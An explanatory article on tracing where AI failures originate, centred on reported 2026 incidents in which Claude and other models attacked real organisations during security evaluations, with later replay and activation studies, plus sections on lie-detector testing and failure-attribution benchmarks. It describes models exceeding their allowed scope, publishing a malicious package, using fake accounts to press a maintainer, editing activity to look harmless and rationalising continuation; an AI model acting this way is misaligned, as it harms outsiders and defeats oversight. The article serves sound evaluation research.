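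A final answer reveals less than the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched 10,506 cases for words referring to the hint. In 55.4% of them, the reference appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. An investigator who has only the final answers would therefore see no reference to the hint in about two-thirds of cases. But a model that mentions a hint in its reasoning has not necessarily admitted relying on it.

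The rates may not carry over to agents on long tasks. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything first, but it may struggle to carry out a complicated plan without written reasoning. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought that the most sophisticated known examples of deception still depended on written reasoning. They also warned that more capable models might need it less, or might learn to write it in a form that a monitor can't read.

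### Testing a lie detector requires known lies

A detector that could identify when a model knowingly misreports would settle many of these cases. But to test such a detector, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these, because labelling an example requires knowing the model's beliefs and aims, which is what the detector is supposed to help establish.

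Researchers can collect labelled examples of deception in several ways, but none makes the labels fully reliable. They can prompt a model to deceive, but it may treat the prompt as fiction. Given a prompt about a secret agent from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote stage directions for its character along with the false statement. Researchers can take labels from chains of thought, but any deception the model doesn't write down is then labelled honest. A detector could do well on such labels just by recognising written plans, so its score wouldn't show whether it catches other deception. Researchers can also train a known belief into a model, but they still have to check that the training worked, using the same uncertain methods.

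Behaviour that looks deceptive may also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog changes its approach when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what the listener seems to know. If the model's false statements don't change in response, they look more like a trained reflex than a strategy.

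Observers can usually guess an animal's goal, such as food, and infer its belief from its action, but with a language model they may know neither the goal nor the belief. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, with beliefs as a further unknown. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict their statements. Cooney and colleagues later partly took this approach.

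Smith and colleagues don't claim that detectors must fail. A detector trained on simple lies may well work on strategic ones, but researchers would need some confirmed strategic lies to find out.

### Separating pairs of origins

Each method in this table can separate origins that look alike if the assumption in the last column holds. Investigators can test some of these assumptions, for example by checking whether a description gives away the answer, but they cannot confirm the assumption about competence from behaviour alone.

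| Possible origins | What can separate them | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Misread input or faulty reasoning | Replace the input with a correct description | The description does none of the reasoning |
| Lost information or ignored evidence | Ask a simple question that depends on the information | The question doesn't prompt a new, more careful reading |
| Biased perception or biased reporting | Compare with a condition that doesn't distort perception | The reporting bias is the same in both conditions |
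| Ignored evidence or knowing misreport | Remove the incentive and replay the report | The system becomes fully honest, and nothing before the report changes |
| Honest mistake or biased reasoning | Change which conclusion is convenient | The change doesn't affect what the evidence supports |
| Trained reflex or deliberate deception | Change what the listener appears to know | The system notices the change and could adapt to it |
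| Wrong goal or poor pursuit of the right one | Find situations where the two predict different actions | The system is competent enough in those situations |

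## What did investigators find when AI models attacked real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed.

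Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July and describes three incidents among 141,006 runs:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
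- An internal research model lost its assigned target partway through, went looking for it on the internet and broke into an unrelated company's system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it, in four separate runs.

The symptom was the same each time, an attack on an outsider. Anthropic's account of the origin changed within six weeks.

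### The July explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The models believed this because their prompts wrongly described them as offline, and Anthropic called their conclusion arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test.

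The evidence that Mythos 5 believed its environment was staged came from its chain of thought. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later dismissed this concern. It did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' date of 2026, which was correct, as proof that someone had staged the environment. Anthropic added that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

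Critics objected online that nobody can tell what a model believes from its chain of thought alone. They suspected that models adopt whatever beliefs let them finish a task, and saw the argument from the date as an example. They wanted Anthropic to read the model's activations, and to test whether the attack stopped if a remark that the internet looked real was inserted. One critic warned that even a good reading might show that the model really believed it was in a simulation, because it could have deluded itself. Others took the July account as mildly good news, since a confused model should be easier to guard against than one that knows it is doing harm and doesn't care.

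### The September reversal

On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its explanation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about belief "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly. The misconfiguration was still the immediate cause, but Anthropic now also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning meant interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Recklessness meant being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

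By then Anthropic had done most of what the critics had asked for. It had interrupted recorded runs to question the models, replayed the runs with edits, and examined the models' activations. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

### Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence

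Anthropic showed each tool output from the PyPI run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies took 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. In the chain of thought from the run itself, the model clearly did so for only three outputs, about 1%. It treated 72% as part of a simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%.

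So Mythos 5 could recognize the signs. The gap between 1% and 79% is weaker evidence of bias, though, because the copies had not seen the prompt and Anthropic asked them the question directly. A model told it is offline has some reason to mistake a real web page for a replica.

The prompt stayed the same throughout the run, so it can't explain why the model's answers changed. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% within 200 more actions and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, over a thousand actions later, even though signs of the real internet had accumulated. The share also jumped at each compaction, falling to near zero after the first and rising to about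 40% after the second, so the answers seem to have depended heavily on how the context described events.

Mythos 5 also contradicted itself when asked follow-up questions. When it conceded some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it went back to insisting that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. It had received no new information except the question, which is a reason to doubt that the revision was sincere.

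Anthropic also told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note that operators would not read. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Since only the supposed audience had changed, this suggests that the model held back some concerns when it expected people to read them. The effect is modest, and the model may have taken the offer of privacy as a hint that it had something to confess.

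### Doubt did not stop it, but certainty did

Anthropic used edited replays to test whether Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated. If so, evidence to the contrary should have made it attack less. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan, and changed the preceding tool output to look more clearly real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays either way. In one, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation.

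In a blunter edit, Anthropic added a single line telling the model that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then never tried to publish the package by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation and been too stubborn to give up that belief without proof. Or it may have needed the simulation as an excuse, which the added line took away. Either would lead the model to ignore hints but stop when told outright. It was reckless in both cases, because it went ahead while acknowledging that real people might be affected.

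Reminders about the rules wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two July incidents. Instructions can also lose influence as a context fills up, but three turns add little to a run of nearly 1,900 actions. The replays all begin from a history that already contains the model's earlier decisions, so they show how hard it was to stop Mythos 5 once it had started, but not how often it would start.

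### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph of text, and the template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in similar control sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the chain of thought called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalising, for example "building a justification for continuing", in 4% of the answers where Mythos 5 denied doing harm.

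Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and notes that the last one has a benign reading. The model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, so "building a justification" may simply describe that argument. The 44 cases are open to similar doubt. In one description, a "real" payment page had loaded, which could mean only that the page worked. The autoencoder can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning.

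### A model that checked and got it wrong

The internal research model behaved more carefully, at least at first. The test environment shut down the model's target after 24 hours, as configured. The model searched for the target, reached the internet, and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then assumed neighbouring machines were targets meant for other contestants and broke into one of them.

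The evidence was more mixed than in the PyPI run. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies were implausibly fast. Even so, the model interpreted the evidence one-sidedly. It took 31% of these observations as signs of the real internet during the run, while a separate copy of the model took 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the original conclusion was not due to chance. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, the model at least partly agreed every time.

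This run ended when the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic wrote that this was consistent with more advanced models responding better. Later replays weakened that interpretation, because the model backed off only 5.5% of the time when it was restarted from the same point and given up to ten more actions. It never backed off when the company name was made up, so the real name mattered, but the model had probably stopped by luck in the original run. Anthropic notes that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually, provided the chances are fairly independent.

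In another replay, Anthropic changed the model's incentives by telling it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. The model gave up within four turns every time when it was restarted shortly after its target went down, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when it was restarted after it had deliberated about the internet. When the model didn't have this option but saw unambiguous evidence that the systems were real, it left them alone but always began searching for another target that might be simulated.

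### A real target and an assumed permission

Opus 4.7's chain of thought mentioned a real website and real users. When Anthropic asked during the attack whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also answered that it was authorised to be there. It had inferred that a system with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be part of the exercise. When Anthropic asked exactly who had given permission, the model answered every time that nobody had.

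The replays confirm that permission was the deciding factor:

| What Anthropic added to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because Opus 4.7 already accepted that it was. The model responded to evidence about permission when it had some, but almost never looked for it. In replays of the key moments, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time in its chain of thought.

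The early version of Opus 4.6 also treated outside machines as part of the exercise, though it never called them simulated. It had broken its own target by accident and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to quit seven more times before the run ended. Anthropic has examined this incident much less closely than the others.

### Did training cause the bias?

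Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training, but it found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was only simulated. In those episodes, the website was in fact simulated. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations might come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Some of the errors would then be honest mistakes, but this wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 continued after admitting that the target might be real. The behaviour also became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have been steadily rewarding it.

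The evidence is better on what could have reduced the bias. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that taught it to respect limits, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model only for accepting that it was impossible. Anthropic released a version trained without these tasks, which its staff found more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with more of these tasks. A language model then scored bias from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias, on only 12 scenarios. The original checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the new version 2.8.

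### The UK institute's separate incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Some prompts were misconfigured, which made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits, but agents also exceeded the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed.

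In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI wrote in August that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It was more cautious in judging what a model believed than Anthropic had been five days earlier.

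AISI published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues took the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and compacted its history into a summary. They neutralised the original wording, which had called the maintainer a "persona", then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

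With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be out of scope and harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers note that a prohibition in a summary may carry less weight than one in the user's instructions. They also counted preparations for an attack as continuing it.

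Like Mythos 5, other models showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Such a gap does not prove that a model had the harm in mind while attacking, because the question may have prompted the thought. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. The model would then make the judgement only when asked, and would have no hidden belief to report.

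The investigators also listed 15 kinds of reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers also keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Every invalid reason favoured continuing. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

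AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", which is the same diagnosis as Anthropic's biased reasoning. The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and could more easily overlook a bad argument for that conclusion than one against it.

The study has other limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers only security challenges, relies heavily on what models write about themselves, and uses simulations that the models sometimes recognise as such. The link to training is a hypothesis because AISI lacks detailed information about how the models were trained.

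On the same day, Anthropic released its own analysis of the AISI incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In July, Anthropic had described a model with a mistaken belief.

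### Did newer models improve, or recognise the test?

AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. AISI therefore can't say whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising the test.

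XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic, which gives more credit to training. The experiment with extra training tasks supports Anthropic, because the bias fell when the training changed. But it doesn't settle the matter, since training could also make a model better at spotting tests. Anthropic is cautious about its own simulations. In its version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

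Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks the people it meets are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. This makes the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hard to interpret. The model tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported more unsanctioned activity than in earlier OpenAI models. But the model also stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

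An outside investigation could help, since Anthropic has been studying its own models and worked closely with AISI on the second incident. Both have agreed to share transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents by early December 2026. Its August report with Redwood Research covers a separate attack, by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of another Anthropic document for METR, relying only on that document, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

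### Which category fits each case?

| Case | Best-supported category | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Ignored evidence | Whether it ever knew that "this is a simulation" was false |
| Internal research model | Ignored evidence | How far the mixed signals excused its conclusion |
| Opus 4.7 | Ignored evidence, about permission | Whether it ignored evidence or never asked the question |
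| Early Opus 4.6 | None yet | Nearly everything, as Anthropic ran no replays |
| Mythos 5 and the maintainer | Knowing misreport to the maintainer, and ignored evidence about who the maintainer was | Whether it knew that the maintainer was real |

Input misperception fits poorly, although the July account came close to that explanation. The models generally read the text in front of them correctly. Mythos 5 remarked that PyPI's defences against bots smelled like the real internet, and the internal model identified a genuine certificate. But they drew the wrong conclusions from such observations. The false statement in the prompt did mislead them, but the people running the test made that error, and the models had ample evidence that the statement was false.

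How to classify Opus 4.7's failure depends on whether a missing permission counts as evidence. The model could see real users' data and had no sign that the company had agreed to anything, which should have been enough to make it ask. This looks like what Reason calls a rule-based mistake, in which the model misapplied the rule that anything it could reach under the right name was a target.

The fake accounts are the clearest knowing misreport. Mythos 5 had created them itself, so it presumably represented them internally as fake when it used them to pose as other people. This holds even if it thought the maintainer was simulated, though that belief would affect how much blame the deception deserves. The evidence of knowing misreport is weaker for its statements that the internet or the maintainer was simulated. The private answers, the contradictions and the activations all hint that it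 was less sure than it claimed, but none of them shows that it represented the opposite as true.

Investigators could narrow this down by offering Mythos 5 the chance to end the task without penalty, then asking it whether the internet is real. Anthropic reported making that offer only to the internal model, and measured whether it gave up. If the offer made Mythos 5 more likely to say yes, investigators would still need to find out whether the goal of finishing the task had changed what the model believed or only what it said.

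## How reliably can people and models assign a failure to a stage?

Anthropic spent six weeks on replays and other tests before it replaced its first explanation of the July 2026 incidents. For most failures, someone reads the log once, or has a language model read it, and picks a label from a list. Readers often disagree on the label, and even when they agree, they can be wrong about where the failure began.

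### What the schemes sort on

Many lists mix symptoms with origins. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 ways in which groups of cooperating agents fail. One entry is repeating a step, which an observer can see. Another is losing the conversation history, which could be why the agent repeated the step. An agent that does both fits both entries. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that similar-looking failures can have different root causes.

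ErrorAtlas, a list of errors in single answers rather than agent runs, has the same mixture. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared each wrong answer with correct ones and named the first major error. The category "computation error" indicates roughly what went wrong in producing the answer, but "missing required element", one of the most common categories, describes only the result, because the model may have overlooked the instruction or read it and disregarded it.

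Two schemes for classifying agent failures record symptoms separately from origins. Shah and colleagues worked from faults that developers had already repaired, which helps because a repair shows what needed changing. Li and colleagues record the stage, whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible, the kind of failure, and the capability involved, such as perception or reasoning.

| Scheme | Categories | Cases | How the categories arose |
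|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 14 | 150 runs | Researchers read the runs and grouped what they found |
| ErrorAtlas | 17 | About 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models | A language model labelled the errors and grouped the labels |
| Agent-fault taxonomy (Shah) | 34 fault types, 12 groups of symptoms, 12 of root causes | 385 faults, sampled from 13,602 reports and fixes | Two researchers grouped the faults in batches |
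| Workflow taxonomy (Li) | 65 types | 397 records from papers, 1,196 from the code-sharing site GitHub | Researchers drafted it from the papers and revised it against GitHub |

The AI Incident Database contains less information about each failure because it relies on public reports. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed a classification for it that covers a system's goal, its methods and the technical cause of its failure. Outsiders nearly always know the goal but seldom the cause, so experts infer the cause, and the scheme separates known causes from potential ones. The other schemes would benefit from the same distinction.

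The source of the cases also affects which origins look common. In Li and colleagues' data, 77.3% of the GitHub failures belong to the execution stage, compared with 30.7% of those from papers. Misinterpreted input accounts for 8.6% of the failures from papers and only 1.0% of those on GitHub. Developers who file bug reports can easily see that a tool call failed, but not how the model interpreted its input. Li and colleagues therefore warn against treating these shares as the true frequencies of each kind of failure.

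### Agreement, and what it leaves out

Raw agreement between two coders can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Li and colleagues judged whether MAST could describe each of 50 failures, once by inspecting the failure itself and once by looking up its type in a table that matched their categories to MAST's. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 failures (72%), but most answers were "no" under both methods, with 39 by inspection and 33 by the table.

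That sounds respectable, but methods that say "no" this often would agree on many cases by luck. The chance that both say "no" or both say "yes" is

0.78 × 0.66 + 0.22 × 0.34 ≈ 0.59.

Cohen's kappa, on which the two coders of airline accidents scored 0.71, corrects for this:

(0.72 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.32.

Human coders did better when they applied Li and colleagues' own scheme. A second person labelled a sample of the failures without seeing the original labels, with these kappas:

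| What the coders had to decide | 150 failures from GitHub | 80 failures from papers |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Agreement in an earlier pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, before the researchers tightened their definitions. MAST has a higher kappa, 0.88, but it comes from three people labelling 15 runs. A language model applying MAST reached 0.77 against human labels. Shah and colleagues report kappas of 0.83 and 0.86, but these measure agreement on which software projects to include and how to sort them, not on how to classify the faults.

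Some judgements are harder to agree on. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents working together had properly established the facts they needed to share. Their agreement was 0.398 on a version of kappa for more than two coders. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three models attributed failures differently even though they were given the same definitions, the final response of each failed run and the correct answer.

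High agreement would not show that coders had found the right stage, because two coders can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the coding agent misreads its test log, and nothing in the record reveals the mistake until the agent reports in its closing message that all tests passed. Li and colleagues' rule for such cases is to use the stage where the defect first became visible, so both coders will choose the final stage, composing the response, even though the failure began earlier. Clear rules raise kappa in such cases without helping coders identify where the failure began.

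### Can a model find the mistake?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark in which a model receives the log of a failed run by several agents and must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. Reading logs by hand is slow, and three experts spent 84 hours labelling the benchmark's 184 runs. A step is a position in the log, so even a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent misread something, ignored it or misreported it.

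The best method in 2025 named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the best average for the step was only 14.2%. The newest results are much better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these scores for finding the exact step, shown here with two baselines from the original study:

| | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
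|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step (2025) | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 46% | 39% |

The best models miss about half the mistakes in short logs and three-fifths in long ones. The percentages for long logs imply a test set of 28 logs, so the difference between 36% and 39% is one log.

Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of small open models. Qwen 7B named the right step in 13% of the short logs when it judged them step by step, while a probe found it in 48%. They conclude that such models contain more information about the failure than appears in their answers, though a probe can find information that a model doesn't use. The probe was also trained on labelled logs, so it may have learned where in a log the labelled mistake tends to fall. Strengthening the link between the parts of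 the network that locate the mistake and those that write the answer raised Qwen's own score to 30%, which suggests that the model could use some of the information.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, in which a model has to find each of 841 errors in 148 agent runs and put it in one of more than 20 categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best joint score for location and category in 2025, with 18% on research tasks and 5% on coding tasks, which have longer logs.

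Models recognised some origins much more reliably than others. TRAIL scores each category with F1, which rewards finding real errors and penalises false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.67 on misinterpreted tool outputs, but almost every model scored zero on failures to retain context or instructions. A forgotten instruction is probably harder to notice because the only evidence may be that something is missing from the log, whereas a misinterpretation leaves two passages that contradict each other.

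In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues at Deepchecks, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, had GPT-5.4 judge each model call and tool call separately instead of reading the whole run at once. Its joint score, the share of reported errors that are right, rose from 15% to 62% on research tasks and from 1% to 64% on coding tasks. Missed errors do not lower this score. F1 for the categories, which does count missed errors, rose less, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 on coding tasks.

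TRAIL's human labels are also less certain than they appear. Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement because reviewers changed only 5 to 6% of the entries they checked. But the reviewers were checking existing labels, and accepting a label is easier than assigning one from scratch. Only about 29% of the benchmark's entries contain an error, so if every change was to one of those, reviewers changed roughly a fifth of them.

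*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentScope, a tool that turns a log into a graph of steps, checks separately for each of ten types of failure, and then selects one decisive error. On 303 runs into which the researchers had inserted errors, AgentScope found the exact step 28 to 35% of the time, depending on the underlying model. Asking a model to read step by step never did better than 18%. AgentScope named the right type of failure in 42 to 46% of runs, but the scoring was lenient because the tool could list several types and needed only one to match.

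### The first error

An early misreading can surface many steps later. Suppose the coding agent misreads a time limit of 30 milliseconds as 30 seconds at step 4. It writes code that would be sensible for a 30-second limit, and the tests fail at step 40. A reader who looks for visible errors will blame step 40 or the code written just before it.

Scores on Who&When are low partly because the benchmark can mark a model wrong for naming a different step in the right chain of errors. Bi and colleagues point out that such a chain can have an onset, a visible symptom and a point at which it determines the outcome. Who&When generally labels the onset. When they reviewed the GPT-5.1 answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, they found that many named a later step in the same chain.

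Near misses are common. *DeFA* (2026) reports that models reading step by step found the exact step in 22 to 27% of Who&When runs but came within three steps in about 60%. Some of those near misses are luck, because a range of three steps either way can cover most of a nine-step log.

Always blaming the earliest mistake causes the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if the run would have succeeded had that step been corrected and the later steps adjusted to be correct too. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. Suppose an agent misspells a file name at step 3, notices and fixes it at step 5, and ignores two failing tests at step 30. The run would succeed if step 3 were corrected and every later step went right, so this definition makes the harmless typo the decisive mistake. Bi and colleagues raise a similar objection, which matters more as agents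 get better at repairing their own mistakes.

*RoboQuest* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, instead works backwards from each requirement left unmet at the end, such as an object missing from a tray, through the events that led to it. It ignores errors that the robot later repaired. It also saves the images the model received and records which pixels belonged to each object, so an investigator can check whether an object was visible to the model, which a written log rarely shows.

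The decisive failure may also be that nobody corrected the first mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents often kept their original answer even after receiving corrections or new evidence during a discussion. The initial mistake might be a misreading, but keeping the answer after a correction is closer to ignored evidence, which a label for the first error doesn't record.

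### Correcting the step and running again

A stronger check is to correct the suspected step, replay the run, and see whether the failure disappears. Who&When's definition refers to such a repair, but its labels came from experts who read logs and judged what a repair would have done. The experts marked 15 to 30% of their labels as uncertain before discussing them.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested for decisive steps by replay. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers, and success depended on the final state of a database. The test works as follows:

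1. Apply the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to obtain the target state.
2. Replay the agent's own changes in order, and check after each one whether the correct actions could still reach the target.
3. Call the earliest change that makes the target unreachable the decisive step.

Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, had such a step. The share was about 2% for retail tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks. In the remaining failures, the agent had stopped while success was still possible. No single action ruined the run, so there was no wrong action to correct. (The test would miss a harmful misunderstanding that never changed the database, so it doesn't show that the other runs lacked an origin.)

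Every run in Naagarajan and Streif's dataset needs a label, so by convention the label marks the step where the agent gave up, which is at or near the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, is therefore right 67 to 96% of the time. The same rule does little better than chance on failures with a decisive step that replay can confirm. Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers report how far a method beats the best rule of this kind, because otherwise a high score may only show that the method has learned where the labels usually fall.

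Researchers can also run the test in reverse by inserting an error into a successful run. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs made this way. It includes only runs that failed because of the inserted error. Because the researchers chose each error, they know its position and its kind, such as perception, reasoning or action. Bi and colleagues made their 303 runs similarly and checked each by hand.

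Inserting an error into a run gives much better evidence of cause than reading logs, but agents don't behave identically every time. If an agent fails a fifth of the time without any insertion, about a fifth of harmless insertions will seem to cause a failure if each is tested only once. Repeating the run with and without the insertion would guard against this. Inserted errors may also be easier to trace than natural ones, which can grow out of several small misjudgements.

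As with other edited replays, a repair that works shows which step went wrong, but not necessarily which stage. To narrow down the stage, an investigator can make a smaller repair, such as adding an accurate reading of the log to the agent's notes. If the agent still reports success, something after the reading must have gone wrong. If it now reports the failures, it may have misread or ignored them before.

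### When several repairs would work

Some failures need two errors. The agent misreads its log, then skips a final check that would have caught the misreading, and correcting either one prevents the false report. In other failures, each error is enough by itself. If the code has two unrelated bugs and both make the tests fail, fixing one changes nothing. Rerunning gives opposite results in these two situations:

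| Errors in the run | Correct only error A | Correct only error B | Correct both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure needs both | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Either is enough | fails | fails | succeeds |

A test that corrects one step at a time finds two causes in the upper row and none in the lower one. Investigators who suspect a case like the lower row have to try pairs of corrections. A run with 10 suspect steps has 45 pairs, and one with 30 has 435.

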